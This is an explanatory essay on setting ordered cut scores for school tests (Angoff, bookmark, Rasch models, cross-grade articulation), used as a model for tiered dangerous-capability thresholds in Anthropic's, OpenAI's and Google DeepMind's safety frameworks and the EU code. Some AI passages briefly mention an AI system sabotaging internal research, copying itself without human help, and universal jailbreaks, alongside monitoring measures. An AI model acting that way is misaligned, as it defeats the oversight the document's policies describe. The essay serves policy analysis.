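# Ordered cut scores and cross-grade test standards as a model for tiered AI safety levels

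## Cut scores, performance levels and capability tiers

A cut score is a point on a test's scale that separates one performance level from the next, such as "basic" from "proficient". School testing programmes usually set several cut scores on each test, and since the early 2000s American states have also had to make them agree from one grade to the next. Companies that build advanced AI systems now define levels of dangerous ability, for instance in helping someone make a biological weapon, and state which safeguards each level requires. They have mostly written these levels one at a time, and for one kind of danger at a time. Testing programmes have methods for handling a whole set of levels together, but how much of that would work for AI is an open question.

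### A small school example

Suppose a state gives its fourth-graders a reading test of five short-answer questions, worth one point each, and wants to report something more useful than a score out of five. It chooses three performance levels, or named bands of scores: basic, proficient and advanced. The names come from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests students across the United States.

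Each level needs a level descriptor, a written statement of what a student at that level can do. Zieky and Perie reprint NAEP's descriptors for fourth-grade reading in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. A basic student understands the overall meaning of a text and makes simple inferences from it. A proficient student also draws conclusions, and the link between the text and the inference is clear. An advanced student judges the text critically and notices how authors use literary devices.

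The descriptors don't specify how many of the five points a proficient student needs. Kane, a measurement theorist quoted in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004), distinguishes the level of performance that people have in mind from the number on the score scale that represents it. Standard setting is the organised procedure for translating that level into a number. A panel of judges, typically teachers of the subject, reads the descriptors and recommends cut scores. If the panel sets the proficient cut at three points, a student with two is basic and a student with three is proficient.

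To find the cut score, the judges imagine a borderline examinee, a test taker who only just belongs in the level. A typical proficient student is unsuitable because she is well inside the level, and the judges need to find its lower edge. Zieky and Perie place that edge where the best basic student becomes indistinguishable from the weakest proficient one.

As Zieky and Perie point out, even perfectly chosen and perfectly trained judges would not find a "true" cut score, because a cut score expresses the judges' opinions, and another panel would have different ones. The choice also depends on values. Raising the cut score means that fewer students pass who deserve to fail, but more students fail who deserve to pass. Passing an unqualified airline pilot is obviously worse than failing a qualified one, but reasonable people disagree about which mistake is worse in fourth-grade reading. This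 is one reason why the panel only recommends a cut score. A state board or similar body makes the decision and may choose a different score.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Counting points works as long as everyone takes the same five questions. A student who gets three easy questions right has shown less than one who gets three hard ones right, so testing programmes usually turn to item response theory. This is a family of models that give the chance of success on a task from the test taker's ability and the task's difficulty, with both on the same scale. The simplest member is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model:

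P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance of success is 0.50. When ability is 0.708 higher than difficulty, exp(-0.708) is about 0.49 and the chance of success is 1/1.49, or 0.67. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits. The zero point of this scale is arbitrary because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability.

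More complex models add a parameter for how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test takers, and another for the chance of guessing correctly. The one-parameter model is enough to show how a panel's judgement becomes a cut score.

### Two ways to set one cut

William Angoff described the older method in 1971 and credited it to a colleague, Ledyard Tucker. Each judge estimates, for every question on the test, the probability that a borderline examinee would answer it correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects a borderline examinee to get, and the cut score is the average of these sums across the panel.

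The bookmark method, which Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced in 1996, uses a booklet of questions ordered from easiest to hardest. Each judge places a marker where the borderline examinee's chance of answering correctly drops below 0.67. Item response theory then converts the marker into an ability, which under the one-parameter model equals the difficulty of the last question before the marker plus 0.708.

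The table shows both methods applied to the five-question reading test, with invented numbers. One judge makes the Angoff estimates in the third column. Another uses the bookmark method and places the marker just after question 3. That question has a difficulty of 0, so the cut is an ability of 0.708. The last column gives the chance of success, calculated from the formula, for a student of that ability.

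| Question | Difficulty | Angoff estimate | Chance of success at ability 0.708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | -0.5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Expected points | | 3.00 | 3.05 |

The numbers chosen for this example guarantee that both judges end up near three points. Three questions also come before the marker, but that is a coincidence. The cut is not the number of questions before the marker, though people new to the bookmark method often assume it is. Cizek and colleagues describe a British reading test for 11-year-olds in which none of the twelve judges marked a page beyond the sixth. The cut still came out between 15 and 16 points out of 50, because a student who has a 0.67 chance on an early question also earns some points on the later, harder ones.

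The figure of 0.67 is a convention. Wang, whose 2003 study Cizek and colleagues cite, prefers 0.50 for the one-parameter model. If the marker stayed after question 3, a criterion of 0.50 would lower the cut from 0.708 to 0 and the expected score from about 3.05 points to about 2.4. Judges who understood the new criterion would compensate by moving their markers further into the booklet. When Cizek and colleagues wrote, nobody had established how well judges can use one criterion rather than another.

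In Angoff's method, panelists make an even harder judgement, predicting what share of borderline students would answer a given question correctly. Impara and Plake found in 1998 that even teachers who knew both the test and the students did this poorly. Zieky and Perie therefore want a "reality check" on any method of this kind. Panels commonly judge once, see data on how real students did, and then judge again. The data often include the share of test takers who would fall in each level under the proposed cuts, known as impact data.

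### Why American states needed so many cuts

A dozen teachers can set one cut on one test in two days, but the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 multiplied the number of cuts states needed. Congressional Research Service's *Educational Testing* explains that states taking federal money for disadvantaged students had previously needed reading and mathematics tests at three grade levels. The Act required them to test every grade from 3 to 8 by the end of the 2005–06 school year. As codified in the United States Code's *State plans* (2011), it also required each state to describe two levels of high achievement, proficient and advanced, and a third level, basic, for students still progressing toward them.

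The law names three levels, but some students do not reach basic. FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, pointed out that this leaves a fourth level in practice, "below basic". Four levels need three cuts per test, or 18 per subject over six grades. A state that let basic run down to zero would still need two cuts per test, or 12 per subject.

Zieky and Perie estimate that setting cut scores for reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8, with a separate panel for each test, takes 12 meetings and 312 days of judges' time, not counting staff time. A more serious problem is that if the panels' opinions differ, the cut scores will vary from grade to grade for reasons unrelated to the children. Zieky and Perie warn that proficient sixth-graders could have to know more than advanced seventh-graders. On a vertical scale, which places the tests for different grades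 on one score scale, the same problem might produce a proficient cut of 615 in grade 5 and 575 in grade 6.

The Act required that parents receive individual reports on how their child had done against the state's levels, written as far as practicable in language they could understand. A parent could therefore see that a daughter had gone from proficient in fourth grade to basic in fifth, but could not tell from the report alone whether she had fallen behind or the fifth-grade panel had been stricter.

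The cuts mattered even more to schools, because the Act set a goal of every student reaching proficient within twelve years and imposed sanctions for falling short. But it let each state define "proficient". Education Week (2002) reported that Louisiana would count students as proficient for federal purposes if they reached the state's "basic" level, and that it had renamed its own proficient level "mastery" to avoid confusion. Two states could therefore report the same percentage of proficient students while using quite different standards. Within a state, pressure to make the cuts consistent across grades led to vertical articulation, the practice of reviewing and adjusting them so that they form a coherent sequence. REL Southeast's *What research has been conducted on vertical articulation across grades* (2017) lists several articles that trace this work to the Act.

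### Tiered AI safety levels

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that this version paired levels of AI capability with required protections under the name "AI Safety Levels", and that the company committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps that name only for protections already in use and is built around capability thresholds, which are described levels of AI ability at which stronger safeguards are needed. Each threshold belongs to a risk domain, a kind of danger that the developer assesses separately. Some developers add an alert threshold, a lower trigger meant to give early warning. To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer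 runs a set of tests called an evaluation suite and weighs the results along with other evidence. The other evidence can be decisive. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met because of what it expected from future models, while holding that its newest released model had probably not met it. Outsiders may also read the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

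### Three correspondences

A capability tier is the band between two ordered capability thresholds in one risk domain. Anthropic's policy gives a clear example in chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold is the ability to give significant help with known kinds of weapon to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher threshold is the ability to substitute for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need for a new kind of weapon. A model that has passed only the lower threshold is in the tier between them, much as a proficient student is above one cut score and below the next. The wording of a threshold serves as the level descriptor, and the counterpart of the borderline examinee is an imagined model that only just meets that wording.

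Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been passed. In Kane's terms, the company has a level of performance in mind but no fixed point on a scale to represent it. A standard-setting panel is in the same position on the first morning of its meeting, when it has the descriptors but the judges have not yet looked at the test.

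**School subjects and risk domains.** A state gives "proficient" one general definition for both reading and mathematics, then writes a separate descriptor for each subject. An AI developer could do the same for biological weapons and cyberattack, so that a given tier meant something comparable in both, though it is less clear whether it should. Anthropic dropped one plan to define evaluations a whole level at a time, reasoning that capability thresholds do not naturally group into discrete levels. The comparison does help with the simpler question of whether a low result in one domain can offset a high one in another. School tests sometimes allow this, for example between algebra and geometry, but a model's weakness at hacking clearly should not offset its skill with pathogens.

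**Tests for successive grades and successive evaluation suites.** A fifth-grade test is harder than a fourth-grade test and has different questions, but the testing programme still has to relate results on one to results on the other. AI developers face a similar problem whenever a suite becomes too easy for their models and they replace it with a harder one. Anthropic said in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

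The correspondence between grades and evaluation suites is the loosest of these, because only a grade has its own curriculum. NAEP's fourth-grade descriptors refer to text appropriate for fourth-graders, and the standard for proficiency is supposed to rise as children learn more. On a vertical scale, the proficient cut should therefore be higher for grade 6 than for grade 5. A capability threshold, however, should stay fixed from one suite to the next. If a model can help an undergraduate make a known biological weapon, that ability is equally dangerous whether it is tested with this year's suite or a harder one next year.

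## How AI developers define their tiers today

A capability threshold can stay fixed only if the developer defined it precisely to begin with, and developers have repeatedly found that they had not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that pairs dangerous abilities with safeguards, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for something similar. But the number of thresholds varies between risk domains, even within a single company, and two tiers with the same name can have different consequences.

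### Anthropic's single ladder, 2023 to 2025

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy was closer to a school testing programme than anything the company has published since. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, formed one ladder, and each level's name applied to both models and safeguards. A model that became able to give real help with biological weapons moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3. Anthropic then had to add stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. At the time, it could not tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

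To fill that gap, the company promised to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so the tests for ASL-4 had to exist when the first ASL-3 model did. This is sensible in any kind of standard setting, because a state that looks at this year's scores before deciding what "advanced" means can put the line wherever is convenient.

Anthropic also meant to choose the tests in advance, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it was testing and the threshold. This approach lasted a year. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) listed where it had fallen short. One round of evaluations was three days late. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company's techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence anyway. Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy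 with ones it considered better, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. The company judged that none of this had created much risk, which is plausible, but a rule that can treat switching to a better test as a violation will not last long.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, replaced prespecified tests with an affirmative case, an argument that a model is sufficiently far from the thresholds. One reason was that Anthropic's best tests were changing quickly. Anthropic also objected that a test chosen in advance may miss new dangers, or may be triggered long before a model is actually dangerous. An affirmative case is more flexible, but it is harder to judge than whether a score is above a cut, because competent readers can disagree about whether the argument is good enough.

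In the same version, Anthropic used "ASL" only for groups of safeguards and set separate capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needed. It wanted to match safeguards to particular abilities instead of to broad classes of model. One of its original thresholds was for autonomous replication, which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching that threshold would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it worked out what the threats were.

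An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company, whenever it upgraded a model to ASL-3 safeguards, to run a follow-up assessment confirming that the model needed nothing stronger. According to the same passage, Anthropic was still defining the thresholds that would call for ASL-4, so ASL-3 had no defined upper limit. This made the assessment hard to carry out, just as it is hard to confirm that a student is below the advanced level on a test before that level has been defined.

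Version 2.1, of March 2025, filled some of the gaps by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states and splitting the threshold for automated AI research in two. The lower research threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Weapons and AI research now each had a lower and an upper threshold.

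But in version 2.1 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it committed to reconsidering the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. This is a kind of joint review, and the closest any of Anthropic's versions comes to vertical articulation. Anthropic gave no rule for comparing one threshold with another, though, and the review would happen only after a model had already made an upgrade necessary.

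### Version 3 and its four thresholds

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that it had to. The company says it found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected, and that in several cases a model had clearly come close to a threshold but nobody could establish whether it had passed. In biology, the main example, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes.

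Something similar happened with automated research when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic determined that the model had not reached the lower of its two research thresholds, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published the kind of sabotage risk report that the threshold would have required. Treating a borderline model as though it has crossed a threshold is practical as long as the safeguards are not too burdensome, because the developer does not have to wait for proof.

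The safeguards required at higher levels may not be achievable. RAND, a research institute, defines five security levels for protecting model weights. The fifth is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and RAND describes it as currently impossible. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but said this would have defeated their purpose. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

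GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, including its key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. On that reading, the earlier thresholds were less binding than many people assumed.

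The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, the lower for known kinds of weapon and the upper for new kinds. The other two cover automated research and AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

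The consequences of crossing a threshold vary widely. For known weapons, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, including classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. For new weapons, it will extend those protections to more uses and send policymakers recommendations on detecting the threat early. For sabotage, the plan is to describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular Risk Reports. For automated research, Anthropic plans many projects, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour.

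The industry recommendations are more uniform, since each calls for the developer to make a strong argument that some kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation at the lower weapons threshold but states no such expectation for the upper one.

### The automated research threshold

Anthropic revised this threshold twice between February and July 2026. It is now met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

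The doubling needs some arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so that the effective scale of training grows by 3 × 3 = 9. Twice the rate of progress means two normal years' growth in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81, and not 18. More generally:

growth in one year = (normal yearly growth)^a

Here a is the acceleration factor, and the threshold is a = 2. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.

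Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers pointed out could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified the pace of progress in version 3.1. Version 3.4 covered a harder case, in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays flat because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing process. The company concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

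Each revision makes sense, but a school that rewrote its descriptor for "proficient" twice in five months could not compare this term's results with last term's, even if the new wording expressed what the teachers had meant all along.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of 2. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. On the illustrative baseline above, that would mean growth of about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at a factor of 2, a difference too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect.

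METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner adds that METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold, but that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

A second study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered a later period. Its evaluators spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Most of the team held this view, but Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The evidence included a composite index of benchmark scores. METR roughly estimated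 that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help competitors accelerate. That is a reasonable concern if faster AI progress is the danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement at the threshold where the evidence is most disputed.

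Anthropic announced its decision in its filings for a stock market listing, three versions of which Zinner compared. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it might be about to meet the threshold. The decision itself appeared in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November. In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic cites its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations of future models. Anthropic also removed an earlier statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

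Zinner points out that this is compatible with the company's doubt, published a day earlier, that its newest released model had met the threshold, since one judgement is about a single model and the other about a trend. This makes the threshold unlike any cut score, because nobody rates a student "proficient" on the grounds that the school is improving quickly. Judging by the trend makes sense here because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for them will decide too late. But the decision then rests on forecasts, which are even harder for outsiders to check than test results.

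It also leaves a term in the policy unclear. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the automated research threshold, and several commitments depend on that definition. One requires outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. Another applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If the company meets the threshold through its overall pace, it is unclear which model, if any, counts as highly capable. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

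On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The plan attached to the threshold contains no such pause, although the policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors (Amodei, 2026).

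### OpenAI: from four levels to two

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, was the closest any of these companies has come to a common set of performance levels. It covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three cuts divided each category into the same four levels (low, medium, high and critical), for a total of 12 thresholds. A model had to meet the limit in every category, so a good result in one could not make up for a bad one in another. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

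In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to High and Critical, explaining that it had not used Low and Medium in its preparedness work. This is a fair reason, because a level has little practical use if it doesn't change what anyone does. The company also stopped tracking persuasion under this framework, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the tracked categories.

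The two remaining levels have general definitions. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI then wrote a more specific description for each domain, as states do for school subjects. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice with a basic technical background create a known threat, and Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In AI self-improvement, a High model would have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

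These two kinds of High may not be equally serious, and OpenAI treats them somewhat differently. Both call for strong security, but High capability in biology also calls for safeguards against misuse before release. The two levels are therefore less comparable than their shared name suggests.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's early policy also left the safeguards for ASL-4 unspecified, although the company knew roughly which risks it was worried about.

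In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had done much the same with ASL-3 two months earlier, so both companies made their first serious use of an upper tier while unsure whether the system belonged there.

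### Google DeepMind: critical levels and alerts

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, is based on Critical Capability Levels. To set these levels, the company identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm in a domain, then determines the minimum ability the model would need to play a part in them. This method sets thresholds one route at a time. It does not ensure that a level in cyberattack matches a level in biology, or that a domain has more than one level.

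In version 3, released in September 2025, most misuse domains had a single critical level. AI research had two, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and one for fully automating the work of a research team. The company also added a level for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion.

Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones, but only in some domains. A lower tier gives a developer practice in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold before the stakes become extreme. In domains with only a critical level, the developer has to make the most important judgement without that practice.

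Google DeepMind keeps its alert thresholds separate from the critical levels and ties each one to a result on a particular set of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack, and the company concluded after further testing that the model had not reached the critical level. Version 3.1 allows the company to update alert thresholds. In principle, these thresholds are the right thing to leave adjustable, because the described ability can stay the same while the score that indicates it changes with the tests. A developer could also misuse this freedom by raising a threshold whenever a model came close, and the change would look like routine maintenance unless the company published its reasons.

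When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google DeepMind recommends a level of security on RAND's scale. Before releasing the model, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The 2025 version of its framework recommended RAND's second level for biological weapons and cyberattack, and its fourth for full automation of AI research. The same RAND scale applies to every domain, while each domain has its own capability levels. Anthropic also found it easier to rank protections than dangers, and kept the ASL names only for present safeguards.

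### What the European code requires

Companies can use the European Union's code of practice, finalized in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to define "systemic risk tiers" for every systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, though they may also refer to its tendencies or to estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached.

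The last condition brings back much of what Anthropic dropped in March 2025. Once a model reaches the highest tier in a domain, the signatory has to define another above it, so there is always a further threshold to measure against. The code doesn't require signatories to define every tier at once, and a company could comply with a single tier per risk as long as its models stayed below it.

Measurability is the harder requirement to meet, and it is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's reluctance to specify its evaluations in advance. The company addresses regulatory requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, which makes the two positions formally compatible but does not settle whether it has a measure for its next tier.

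The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must use tiers for these four risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. Before going ahead, a signatory must judge that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The code leaves each company to decide how to combine a high tier in one domain with low tiers in the other three, and it does not require a tier in one domain to correspond to a tier in another.

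### Thresholds by domain, and the case for keeping them separate

The table shows the number of ordered thresholds in each company's framework. The Google DeepMind column includes only critical levels, not the tracked levels that version 3.1 added in some domains.

| Risk domain | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 2: known weapons, new weapons | 2: High, Critical | 1 |
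| Cyberattack | None | 2: High, Critical | 1 |
| Automated AI research | 1, with two ways to meet it | 2: High, Critical | 2: acceleration, full automation |
| Sabotage or loss of control | 1 | None | 2, both exploratory |
| Manipulation | None | None | 1 |

OpenAI's column is the tidiest because its levels share general definitions. The other companies added a threshold wherever they saw a specific danger. They have good reasons for this, though a measurement specialist might find it untidy.

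Under the 2023 ladder, a single dangerous ability moved the whole model up to ASL-3 and required every protection at that level, even though safeguards that work against one danger can be useless against another. According to Anthropic's changelog for version 2.2, of May 2025, the company's main worry about biological weapons was that large numbers of people would gain access to an unguarded model, more likely through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats its safeguards across the board) than through theft. For automated research, it worried that an AI system inside the company would sabotage the work. Screening users' questions does a lot to address the first problem but almost nothing to address the second.

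Abilities also develop at different rates in different fields. A model could be excellent at programming and mediocre at biology, or the reverse, and the next model might change the order. A developer that insisted on matched levels would have to delay a threshold it needed now until it had worked out the equivalents in other fields, or invent meaningless ones. OpenAI's low and medium levels suggest that tiers that exist mainly to complete a grid are of little use.

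A detailed list of safeguards for ASL-4 would have been guesswork in 2023 because nobody had seen an ASL-4 model, whereas teachers on a standard-setting panel have met advanced students. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future levels and prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument has to cover.

These are strong reasons not to put different domains on one scale, but much weaker reasons to define each threshold only when a model is about to reach it. In March 2025, Anthropic stopped grouping thresholds into levels and also dropped its promise to define the next evaluations in advance, but its stated reason applies only to the grouping. A developer could commit to having the next biological threshold and its tests ready before any model reached the current one, without committing to anything on cyberattacks.

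## Setting several ordered cuts on one test

A developer that wants its next threshold ready before a model reaches the current one must set at least two cuts on the same body of evidence. School panels routinely do this, often recommending three cut scores for one test at a single meeting.

Setting several cuts adds constraints. Judges have to imagine three borderline examinees and keep them distinct. The cuts must be in the right order and far enough apart for the levels between them to be useful. Neighbouring levels also share a cut, so a panel that raises the proficient cut makes the basic level wider, even if nobody has changed their mind about what "basic" means.

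### Angoff ratings for three borderline examinees

Angoff's method can also set several cuts on one test. *Making the Cut*, an explainer on state tests, describes judges estimating what proportion of barely basic, barely proficient and barely advanced students would answer each question correctly. For one question, a judge might write 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85, which are the points that question adds to her basic, proficient and advanced cuts. If her estimates never fall from one level to the next, her three cuts will be in order too.

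The method also works outside schools. *PRO-Angoff method for remote standard setting* describes panelists using it to separate patients with digestive disease into good, moderate and poor groups. For each question about symptoms, such as how often a patient had difficulty swallowing, the panelists estimated the average answer of patients on the good/moderate borderline and of those on the moderate/poor borderline. Higher scores meant worse symptoms, so the estimates for the moderate/poor borderline were higher.

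The main drawback is labour, because judges have to consider every question again for each cut, as Ferrara, Perie and Johnson point out in *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise*. Twelve panelists working on a national fourth-grade mathematics test each rated 101 questions for three cuts, over three rounds. Each panelist made 303 estimates per round, or 909 altogether.

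Cizek and colleagues describe a quicker version in which judges only say whether a borderline examinee would answer each question correctly. This can bias a cut when the questions are similar in difficulty, and with several cuts it can leave a level that no score falls in. Suppose a test has ten identical questions, and borderline basic, proficient and advanced students have chances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 of answering each one correctly. Judges who estimate these probabilities would set cuts of 3, 6 and 9 points. Judges who answer yes or no should say no to every question for the basic student and yes to every question for the other two, which gives cuts of 0, 10 and 10 and leaves no possible score in the proficient level.

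### Three bookmarks in one booklet

With the bookmark method, a judge places three markers in the same booklet, so three cuts take three decisions instead of hundreds. Take a test of ten questions with difficulties of -2.0, -1.4, -0.9, -0.5, 0.0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.6. A judge places her markers just after questions 3, 6 and 9. Under the one-parameter model and the usual criterion of 0.67, each cut is 0.708 above the difficulty of the question before the marker:

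- basic: -0.9 + 0.708 = -0.19
- proficient: 0.4 + 0.708 = 1.11
- advanced: 1.9 + 0.708 = 2.61

If the criterion changes to 0.50 and the markers don't move, the cuts equal the difficulties, and all three drop by about 0.71. The table shows the effect. Its last column assumes that students' abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Cut | Criterion | Ability | Expected points out of 10 | Students at or above the cut |
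|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.67 | -0.19 | 4.3 | 58% |
| Basic | 0.50 | -0.90 | 3.1 | 82% |
| Proficient | 0.67 | 1.11 | 6.5 | 13% |
| Proficient | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5.3 | 34% |
| Advanced | 0.67 | 2.61 | 8.5 | 0.5% |
| Advanced | 0.50 | 1.90 | 7.7 | 3% |

Changing the criterion leaves the gaps between the cuts at 1.3 and 1.5 on the ability scale. But a parent would see quite different results, because the share of advanced students grows about sixfold while the share who are at least basic grows by less than half. The gaps in expected points also change slightly.

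Even on the ability scale, the spacing survives only because the one-parameter model treats every question as equally good at separating stronger from weaker students. If questions differ in this respect, known as discrimination, the formula for a criterion of 0.67 becomes:

ability = difficulty + 0.708 / (1.7 × discrimination)

The 1.7 is a conventional scaling constant. Raising the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.67 takes a larger increase in ability on a question with low discrimination than on one with high discrimination, so the cuts move by different amounts when the criterion changes.

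Changing the criterion can even reverse the order of two questions. In the British reading test that Cizek and colleagues use as an example, question 16 has a difficulty of 0.107 and a discrimination of 0.316, while question 6 has a difficulty of 0.247 and a discrimination of 0.866. The ability needed for a 0.50 chance of a correct answer equals the difficulty, so it is lower for question 16. For a 0.67 chance, the ability needed is 1.425 for question 16 and 0.728 for question 6. The two questions are on consecutive pages of a booklet sorted by difficulty, so under the 0.67 criterion, a judge who moved her marker forward one page to raise the standard could lower it by 0.7. Sorting the booklet by the ability needed for a 0.67 chance would fix this, but it would change the order in which the judges read the questions.

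### Sorting whole pieces of work

Essays and long projects don't break up neatly into questions, so in the Body of Work method, judges read everything a student produced and place it in a level without knowing its score. Statisticians then look for the score at which the judges are evenly split between one level and the next.

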